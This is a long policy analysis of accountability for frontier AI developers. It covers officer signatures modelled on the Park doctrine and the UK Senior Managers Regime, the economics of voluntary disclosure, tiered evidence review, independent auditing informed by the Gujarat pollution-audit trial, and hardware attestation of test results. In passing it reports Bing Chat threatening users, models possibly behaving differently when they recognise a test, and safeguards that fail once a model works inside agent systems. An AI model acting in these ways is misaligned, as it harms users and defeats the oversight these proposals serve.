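The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found rodents in a company warehouse in Baltimore. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. But the Food and Drug Administration had written to him the year before about similar conditions in Philadelphia, and largely the same people were responsible for both sites. The Court held that officers with the necessary authority must seek out violations, correct them and, above all, prevent them. An officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

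Courts have since extended the doctrine. In a 1998 water pollution case, an appeals court held that officers can be liable if they have the authority to control the activity behind the discharge, even if they never use it, according to Venable's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (1999). Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017) notes that prosecutors seldom seek prison for supervisors under the doctrine. But Crain (2016), in *Jail Time for Not Knowing*, describes an appeals court upholding prison sentences for two executives "based on their positions of authority and little else". The two ran an egg producer behind a salmonella outbreak and received three months each.

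This doctrine greatly raises q in the deterrence inequality, because the prosecutor no longer has to prove that the officer knew of the violation. The prosecutor must still prove that a violation occurred, which would be hard when the claim at issue is that a model is safe. Inspectors can establish that a warehouse has rats, but experts still disagree about what makes a model unsafe. The doctrine would better fit definite duties, such as keeping the records or running the tests a framework promises. It might also tempt officers to hide problems, because an officer who discovers and reports a violation may already be liable for it. A signature requirement, by contrast, punishes officers for hiding problems.

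Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, is more lenient than *Park*. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Under *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a manager is guilty of misconduct if the firm broke a rule in an area they were responsible for and they failed to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, must prove that failure. It can then fine the manager or ban them from the industry.

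Parliament originally meant to go further. The 2013 version presumed managers guilty unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. A later amendment, reproduced by Better Regulation, deleted that defence and made failing to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so the regulator had to prove that failure.

Senior managers must also tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that updated guidance extends this duty to matters about the managers themselves, such as a prosecution for fraud. A manager can therefore breach the duty by staying silent, even if nobody has signed anything.

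### Objections and replies

Nobody fully understands what a frontier model can do, so an officer's signature on its safety may be worth little. According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some British financial firms similarly complain that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, while the regulator, the FCA, thinks it reasonable to expect a degree of understanding. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) reports that the accountability regime will stay unchanged after a review of AI in retail finance, although the firm expects clarification on autonomous systems.

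For frontier developers, a better reply to this objection is to have officers sign only for what they can know, such as whether the team ran the tests, whether the report includes all the results and whether anyone objected. But then no officer signs for the most important judgement, that the model is safe enough to release.

**Signing becomes a ritual.** There is some evidence for this in Britain, where financial firms must certify every year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 consultation responses. A significant majority wanted this requirement removed from statute, and several said the certificate had become a formality. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year. Many of the respondents were firms that bear the cost, though,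 and a small minority thought the certificates strengthened accountability below the top level. The government will remove the requirement from statute but keep individual accountability for senior managers.

Supporters can reply that a frontier developer would need only a few signatures, each for a particular release, and that a form with specific questions is harder to sign without thinking. Most of the evidence on whether officers report more truthfully once they have to sign comes from American company accounts since Sarbanes-Oxley.

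**The company will appoint a scapegoat.** British firms did something like this before 2001. Samuel, a writer on compliance, recalls that they "gently retired off" compliance officers and other senior managers when regulators threatened more serious enforcement if they didn't. A law can make this harder by specifying the signer's rank, as SB 1047 did. It can also hold several people responsible at once, and in *Park* the U.S. Supreme Court said that liability need not stop at a single employee. But when responsibility is shared, each manager may assume that another is checking. Even so, *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*, published by Corporate Compliance Insights, reports that when British regulators asked whether AI needed its own designated senior manager, most of the feedback was against it, and responsibility for AI there remains spread across the business.

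Indemnities and insurance can reduce a signer's personal loss by covering legal costs and many settlements, but they can't undo a prison term or a ban from the industry. The law can also restrict them. The FCA's handbook forbids firms to pay fines that the FCA imposes on their employees. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to indemnify an officer only for conduct in good faith. But officers who settle without admitting wrongdoing may still get their money back, so a signature law that relied on civil fines alone would need a rule like the FCA's.

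If companies wrote their own statements, their lawyers would probably hedge the wording until it meant nothing. "We believe our testing was broadly consistent with industry practice" is nearly impossible to prove false. The SEC prevents this by prescribing the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, which officers may not change. An AI regulator could do the same and let officers list exceptions separately. If the list were long, the regulator would at least know where to look.

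### Who has proposed it for AI

SB 1047 went furthest of the official proposals, both with its perjury clause and after the clause was removed. Several other proposals, including Anthropic's, name an officer but do not make that person sign. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would do the certifying. The detailed text, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, also gives companies a 30-day right to cure. If that right covered false statements, a company could lie and, once caught, correct the record without penalty.

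The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), would require frameworks to set out named roles, such as an "accountable executive". The executive would not have to sign for the framework, and the Federal Trade Commission would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices.

A false signature can be punished before anyone gets hurt, whereas other proposals would punish the company for the harm it causes, whatever anyone had said beforehand. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill 100 or more people. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues for criminal liability too, because a conviction publicly condemns the company and lets a court order reforms.

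The most direct call for personal certification comes from *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint from outside government and industry. It is posted on Zenodo, where anyone can post research, so its publication there implies no academic or official endorsement. The preprint argues that AI developers report on their own safety under conditions much like those that led to the accounting scandals before 2002. It proposes combining personal certification with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body.

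## The case for handing over the underlying evidence

An officer who asks every reasonable question can still sign a false statement if nobody in the company knows it is false. In 1937 the American drug maker S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recounts how doctors in Oklahoma then reported deaths, and a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the medicine for toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

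A Massengill executive could have truthfully sworn that the medicine had passed all the company's tests, but an outside chemist with the list of tests would have seen that none of them checked whether it was poisonous.

Supporters of full disclosure expect similar mistakes from frontier developers. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 31 of 100 biology questions correctly, below its limit of 40. A reviewer reads the transcripts and notices that the grading program rejected 12 correct answers because they used unexpected units, so the true score is 43. Neither the officer who signed nor the head of testing knew this, so no chain of sub-certificates would have revealed it. The reviewer can also try analyses that the developer never ran, such as recalculating the score without the questions the model refused to answer.

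The reviewer doesn't have to show that anyone lied. To correct the score from 31 to 43, a regulator needs only the transcripts.

### Why silence should look like bad news

In theory, the safest companies should volunteer their evidence and so force the others to follow. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, which economists call the unravelling result, in 1981. Dranove and Jin (2010) describe in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* how the best company discloses to set itself apart, which gives the second best the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

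In a hypothetical market, four developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test that anyone can verify. Customers pay more for a safer model. They know every developer has a score, and if a developer doesn't disclose its own, they value it at the average of all the undisclosed scores.

| Scores disclosed so far | Value of a silent developer | Best developer still silent |
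|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90, gains by disclosing |
| 90 | 50 | 70, gains by disclosing |
| 90, 70 | 40 | 50, gains by disclosing |
| 90, 70, 50 | 30 | 30, gains nothing |

The last developer can stay silent, but customers already assume the worst about it, and they are right.

*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that this argument assumes anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep disclosures truthful. If the developer with a score of 30 could safely claim 90, nobody would learn much from the other disclosures. The case for disclosure therefore depends partly on a penalty for false evidence, which a signature can help to enforce.

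### Why developers stay silent anyway

Dranove and Jin list the assumptions behind the result. Most of them fail for frontier developers.

| Assumption | Frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Companies know the quality of their product, and outsiders know that they know | Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run |
| Disclosure is free | It takes staff time and may reveal secrets or help rivals |
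| Readers draw the right conclusion from silence | Many are too trusting, and few can interpret the evidence |
| Customers will pay for any improvement in quality | Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers |
| Customers all want the same thing | A talent for hacking may attract one customer and alarm another |
| Quality has a single dimension | A model can be harmless in biology and dangerous in hacking |
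| Rivals don't react strategically to one another | A few companies compete closely |
| Everyone knows how widely quality varies | Nobody is sure how dangerous the worst models are |

Voluntary disclosure breaks down largely because customers don't know which tests exist. If the example includes four more developers, none of which has tested its model, customers can't tell an untested model from one with a hidden bad result. Suppose they expect untested models to average 60. The developers with results of 90 and 70 disclose them, while those with 50 and 30 stay silent. Customers then expect models in the silent group to average about 53, so the developer with 50 would lose by disclosing, and the unravelling stops.

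*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes this as one of two classic explanations for why companies withhold evidence. Outsiders may have little information even about a public AI incident. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive with some users and even threatened them, but according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Users had at least seen that behaviour, but when a model does something alarming in a private test, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about.

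The other classic explanation is the cost of disclosing. If disclosure costs each of the original four developers 25, the best one still discloses, because 90 minus 25 is 65, which is more than the 60 it gets by staying silent. Customers then value the other three at 50 each. The developer with 70 would be left with only 45 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, and so do the other two.

However, Bertomeu and colleagues show that companies may all disclose despite the cost if the worst outcomes are extreme enough, since customers then treat silence as a sign of great danger. If the worst model in the example were worth −210 to customers instead of 30, the other three developers would all pay to disclose. Catastrophic AI risk might fit this case, but only if customers expected to bear the losses themselves.

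For a frontier developer, the largest cost may be a rival's reaction. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verified evidence that its AI is dangerous. A public warning lets others prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, and a rival may speed up to catch it. When silence would not prompt the rival to accelerate, the laboratory gives a warning only if

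b − k ≥ K × x,

where b is its benefit from warning, k the cost of preparing the report, K its loss if the rival accelerates and x the chance that the rival does. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead, so the most advanced laboratories withhold evidence most often.

This is a theoretical result, and there is little evidence that companies behave this way. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding says public records can't show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

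Readers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold a result and another had to guess it. Players disclosed good results and hid bad ones, and many of those guessing weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of frontier AI disclosures get little such feedback, since a hidden danger may take years to appear, if it ever does. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants, too, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulators made them.

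All this strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure. A law can require a complete list of tests, so that a developer can't hide a bad result by claiming to have no result. It can also require that the evidence go to experts and be kept from rivals.

### "Trust but verify"

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long report on this approach. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in ineffective policies, the report argues, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes to resolve this dilemma by generating better evidence. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the government would trust them to design their own safety practices. In return, they would disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies would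 check it.

Disclosure can inform future laws as well as expose false statements. A signature helps a regulator hold one company to one claim, while a legislature can use the evidence behind many claims to learn which tests are informative, which safeguards fail, and therefore what the next law should require.

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). They warned that transparency alone would not be enough, because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even though evidence was available, and they also called for independent verification.

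Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as an example of "trust but verify", but the law relies more on trust than on verification because it gives the state little of the underlying evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues, who regard SB 53 as a first step, agree that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

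### Three tiers of disclosure

In most of machine learning, researchers expect more evidence for more important claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in frontier AI safety, more important claims often come with less evidence. An ordinary image-recognition result comes with code, the trained model and a fixed set of test images, while a safety score may come with only a summary statistic. When a developer says outside testers found that its model gave no serious help with weapons, it may offer a few paragraphs and no test protocol.

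They call this an "evidential inversion". They ranked using their own judgement, informed by published indices of company transparency, and did not try to reproduce a sample of results. One index gave AI companies an average score of 40 out of 100 in 2025.

Their proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list every frontier safety claim in a paper, say exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three tiers:

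- Public disclosure is the default. The authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test. The claim then carries full weight.
- Controlled disclosure is for evidence that would be risky to publish. A confidential panel or approved auditors see it, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions. The claim carries strong but qualified weight.
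- Restricted disclosure is for evidence that even a confidential panel can't see. The authors may mention the claim as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

Even without staff to read evidence, a regulator could borrow the rule for restricted claims, which stops a developer from justifying a release with a claim that no outsider can check. But the rule might exclude the most important claims, because Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model can help with biological and similar weapons as an example of restricted evidence. A government laboratory with security clearance could probably review many of these tests, which would leave few claims in the restricted tier.

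A hypothetical case shows how controlled review would work. A paper reports that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons. The review panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules, the score for each prompt and access to the model. It accepts the claim but adds three caveats. The AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the reported result did not allow for this. The testers had not given the model the tools it would have as an agent. Nobody had checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognized the test. An officer could have signed the headline claim in good faith without hearing about any of these problems.

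A conference can set rules only for the papers submitted to it, and developers can publish their safety claims in their own reports instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. A legislature could apply the same tiers without relying on prestige.

### Trade secrets, dangerous details and leaks

Developers have good reasons to be careful with this evidence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) reports that AI companies fear leaks from organizations with poor security, which could expose trade secrets or damage the companies' reputations. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, releasing the exact prompts can make misuse easier. It can also spoil the test, because nobody can be sure that developers haven't trained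 their models on the answers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that details of safeguards could expose their weak points, but considers most of the risks of disclosure minimal or manageable.

Many of these objections apply more to publication than to disclosure to a regulator. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can also make rivals much less likely to speed up after each public warning. But regulators can leak information, so most proposals use redaction, confidential annexes, secure reading rooms or some mixture of these.

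Several of the laws and bills let the developer redact sensitive passages before handing over or publishing a document. Redaction costs little and works even if the reader's security is poor. But the developer usually decides what to remove, and a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that developers may not want to share stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate. For public reports, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a limited time to request redactions while the outside evaluators keep editorial control. Even then, the public has to trust the evaluators. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that key parts of the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview remained redacted, although they consider that release an example of the most cooperative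 disclosure so far.

A confidential annex gives the regulator the sensitive material in a separate document. Because the regulator can see everything, an annex is much better than redaction for checking a claim. But outside scientists can't catch what the regulator misses, and the public can't tell whether the regulator has been too lenient. The regulator also has to store the annex safely. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that a clear, codified process for disclosing flaws could protect private information and build trust between developers and researchers. Such a process could set in advance who may read an annex and when parts of it become public.

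In a secure reading room, reviewers examine the evidence where it is held, either in person or through a secure connection. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a trusted outside body run the system, ban local copies and log every access. This arrangement makes a large leak much less likely, but it slows the work and may prevent reviewers from using their own software. Reviewers who can read transcripts but can't run code can't reanalyse the data, and reanalysis is one of the main reasons for disclosure. If the developer runs the room, it can also see from the access logs which files interest the reviewers.

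### Files that nobody reads

A regulator could receive millions of pages and learn nothing from them. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their panel would need 40 to 60 hours of expert time for each paper, and they limit their first trial to five papers per conference cycle. If a developer made ten claims about a new model and each took as long to review as a paper, one expert would need 400 to 600 hours, or 10 to 15 weeks of full-time work. A developer could also hide one bad run among thousands of harmless ones.

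The list of claims would help here, provided it names the files that support each claim. The regulator could then choose a few claims at random and thoroughly examine the files that support them. Developers wouldn't know which claims it would choose, so they would have a reason to get all of them right. But errors in the unchecked files would go undetected, and a single missed error might be enough to lead to a catastrophe.

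### Companies that stop testing

A duty to disclose can also discourage companies from looking for bad news. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work from 1985 and 1994 showing that when learning about a product's quality costs money, mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to learn less. A drug company that has to disclose everything it finds about side effects might run fewer studies of them.

Suppose a test is equally likely to give a model a score of 90 or 30. If developers must disclose every result, a developer will be worth 60 on average whether or not it tests, so it has no reason to pay for the test. If disclosure is voluntary, a developer can publish a 90 and hide a 30. When half of all developers test, customers value those that publish no score at 50. A developer that tests is then worth either 90 or 50, an average of 70, compared with 50 for one that doesn't. The test pays for itself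 largely because the developer can hide a bad result.

In the example, developers test only to impress customers, which exaggerates the problem. Real developers also test to avoid accidents and lawsuits, and to improve their models. Still, knowing that a regulator will see the result could easily influence a team deciding whether to run one more alarming experiment.

The most direct answer is to make the tests compulsory too. *Certified Safe* proposes a system based on American aircraft certification. While a model is in training, the regulator and the developer agree on safety requirements and on experiments to demonstrate that the model meets each one. The developer can't release the model until it meets them all. An untested model is then worth nothing on the market, instead of 60.

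This works only for the tests on the list, and *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the main challenges. Exploratory tests would remain optional, though they may be the most likely to uncover a danger nobody had thought of. A law could encourage them by punishing developers for concealing bad results but not for finding them. Developers would still have some incentive to skip these tests, because a bad result may delay a release.

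Developers might also choose tests that make their models look good. Dranove and Jin describe a similar problem in medicine, where public report cards may encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

Finally, staff who know that a regulator will read their files may stop writing things down. A record-keeping rule like the one in SB 1047 would protect the raw results, most of which computers can log automatically. It would do less to preserve doubts and disagreements, which staff can discuss in person. To learn about those, a regulator would have to interview people or make an officer swear that nobody had objected.

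## The case for an independent examiner who sees the evidence and signs

An independent examiner could hold those interviews, read the evidence package in confidence, and sign a public opinion on the developer's claim. Supporters think this means a regulator doesn't have to choose between attestation and disclosure, because the public gets a conclusion that an outsider has checked while the evidence stays private.

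The examiner should also have less reason to lie than an officer, who may earn a bonus from an early launch. Examiners make their money by selling opinions, and nobody pays for an opinion they don't believe. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work.

That argument depends on where the examiner's income comes from. Suppose an examiner knows that a client's claim is false. If it refuses to sign, it loses that client, who provides a share s of its income. If it signs, it keeps every client unless someone discovers the falsehood, which happens with probability p and ruins the business. Honesty leaves the examiner with 1 − s of its income, and lying leaves it with 1 − p on average, so lying pays when

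s > p.

An examiner with twenty equal clients has s = 0.05, so a 6% chance of discovery is enough to keep it honest. An examiner with a single client would gain by lying unless discovery was certain. This simple model leaves out fines and conscience, but it shows why financial regulators worry when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are only about five frontier developers, so an examiner that worked equally for all of them and for nobody else would get about 20% of its fees from each.

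### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which an auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole report and might have to sign it, since there is evidence from financial auditing that such signatures improve results. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that test AI models and could gain business from these audits.

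Audits differ greatly in depth, so the proposal defines four levels of assurance. The costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What an auditor could conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
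| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; unredacted safety cases; interviews across the company | The company's test results held up when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
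| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. The audit still depends on attestation, because a false statement from an employee can undermine the auditor's opinion. At level 2, the auditor should catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable results, because it repeats some of the company's tests and reads logs the company did not choose to publish. But it still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. An auditor can rule out most deliberate deception only at levels 3 and 4.

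Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote in January 2026, only level 1 was achievable, and a few pilots existed. In one, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 perhaps by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

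So the audits they recommend for now would mostly catch mistakes and carelessness. To deter lies, a law could require an officer to sign the statements the company gives its auditor.

### How a correct opinion can mislead

Even an accurate audit can give the wrong impression of a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's main chatbot, while an internal model with wider permissions is more dangerous.
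- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- A model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat, but helps once it is part of a larger system that links many steps together.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can steal the model from a poorly protected internal server and run it without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. Each audit opinion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when those conditions changed. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would assume that the withheld evidence was unfavorable.

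The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Without that statement, the company could turn a critical report into a reassuring summary while writing nothing false.

### Private certifiers or government examiners

Brundage and colleagues want most auditors to be private, under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an even larger role for the private sector. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, and each would write its own safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part.

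Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing their models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, arguing that victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time. The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. A developer would also lose it by being reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, so lying to its certifier would expose it to lawsuits that could cost much more than a fine.

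Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. That would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument. If one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all of the certifier's clients to lawsuits at once, and developers could count on that.

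Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, would start with the government. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, states that no healthy market for independent verifiers exists yet. It proposes three phases, and a risk area would move to the next phase only when the regulator certified that enough accredited verifiers were available for it:

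1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one of them while the government assigns the other.

The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase, so that its staff could still check the verifiers' work. If two examinations of the same developer produced very different results, the regulator would investigate. Private verifiers could judge only whether a developer had followed its safety framework. The government alone would decide whether the framework was good enough, because ARI considers that a question of public policy.

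ARI rejects Ball's bargain and would give developers no protection from lawsuits for passing an examination. Brundage and colleagues are cautious about such protection too. They think the case for it is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best safeguards couldn't prevent, and they warn against rewarding companies for shallow audits by unqualified examiners.

The proposals also differ on how much to protect examiners from lawsuits. An examiner is usually much poorer than the companies it audits, and Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of being sued could make examiners turn down the riskiest systems. They suggest narrow protection for honest work that follows good practice. ARI would allow limited protection while the government examines the same developer, but would reduce it once the public relies mainly on private verifiers. That conflicts with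 the FRONTIER Act, which would shield verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe.

### Who pays: the Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they examine. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on the trial, which covered 473 industrial plants.

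Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than proper measurements usually cost, and some auditors apparently weren't taking the measurements.

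The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system that lasted two years:

- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Rechecks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
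- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also ordered rechecks at some of the plants under the old system, to see how honest its auditors were. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for dust from boiler chimneys were over the legal limit, but 59% of the rechecks were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

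The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they were assigned and paid independently. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the new system.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished them most severely. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall roughly halved, although they believed the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

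The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them all together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. The new system also didn't end false reporting. At plants under it, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

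### What Gujarat implies for AI audits

The threat of losing a certificate had done little in Gujarat. That is a warning for Ball's proposal, which relies mainly on a similar threat to keep certifiers from being lenient, although his version would also hurt their clients. He suggests limiting certifiers' ties to industry, such as by making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, but developers would still choose who certified them.

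ARI's proposal is closer to the reformed system. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer. The government's own examinations would serve as rechecks. But developers would still choose the private verifier in the second phase and one of the two in the third, so a reputation for leniency could attract business.

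Brundage and colleagues would let developers pay for audits at the two lowest levels, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. They admit that an auditor might still go easy on a company to win future work. At level 3, they would require another source of funding, and they call for urgent research into alternatives, including insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Insurers want accurate audits because they pay when a risk turns out to be worse than reported. But some have started to exclude harm from AI, and an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has little reason to pay for an audit of that risk.

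An AI audit would be harder to recheck than a chimney reading. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments and methods as the auditors. An AI regulator could have a second examiner rerun a test on the same version of a model, and a large gap between the two scores would be a clear warning. But two honest examiners might disagree about whether the test was hard enough, or whether the model was safe to release. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore suit test results better than overall judgements.

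Random assignment also needs enough qualified examiners. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and METR had between 21 and 50 employees. ARI lists five risk areas, so in its final phase five developers would need fifty examinations per cycle.

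Many of the people best qualified to audit the developers have worked for them or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other experts who own shares help if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

### When a chip signs the result

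Computer engineers also use "attestation" to mean a digital signature made by a computer chip, which this report calls hardware attestation. A person who signs falsely can be punished, whereas a chip's signature is useful because it is very hard to forge. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use hardware attestation to let an examiner test a model without the developer revealing the model or the examiner revealing the test.

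The test runs on a secure processor, which keeps part of the computer sealed off and encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. It works in four steps:

1. The processor loads published software into the sealed area and creates an encryption key there. The chip signs a record of the software and the key, so that the developer and the examiner can check both.
2. The developer encrypts the model, and the examiner encrypts the test code and questions. Only the sealed area can decrypt them.
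3. The sealed area runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a record linking the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and the system publishes the record in a public log.

If the chip is secure, the record proves that a specific test gave a specific score on a specific model. The developer can't pass off a safer model's score as another model's, and nobody can alter the score afterwards. A user can later ask for proof that an answer came from the tested model.

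Everyone still has to trust the company that supplies the secure processor, and researchers have found ways to attack such processors. The parties could repeat the test on chips from several makers, which would make a false result less likely. But it would also increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one chip could expose the model or the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran three standard tests on a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It was about 100 times slower than an ordinary graphics processor, and processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a similar system on such processors, but only with small models not in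 commercial use.

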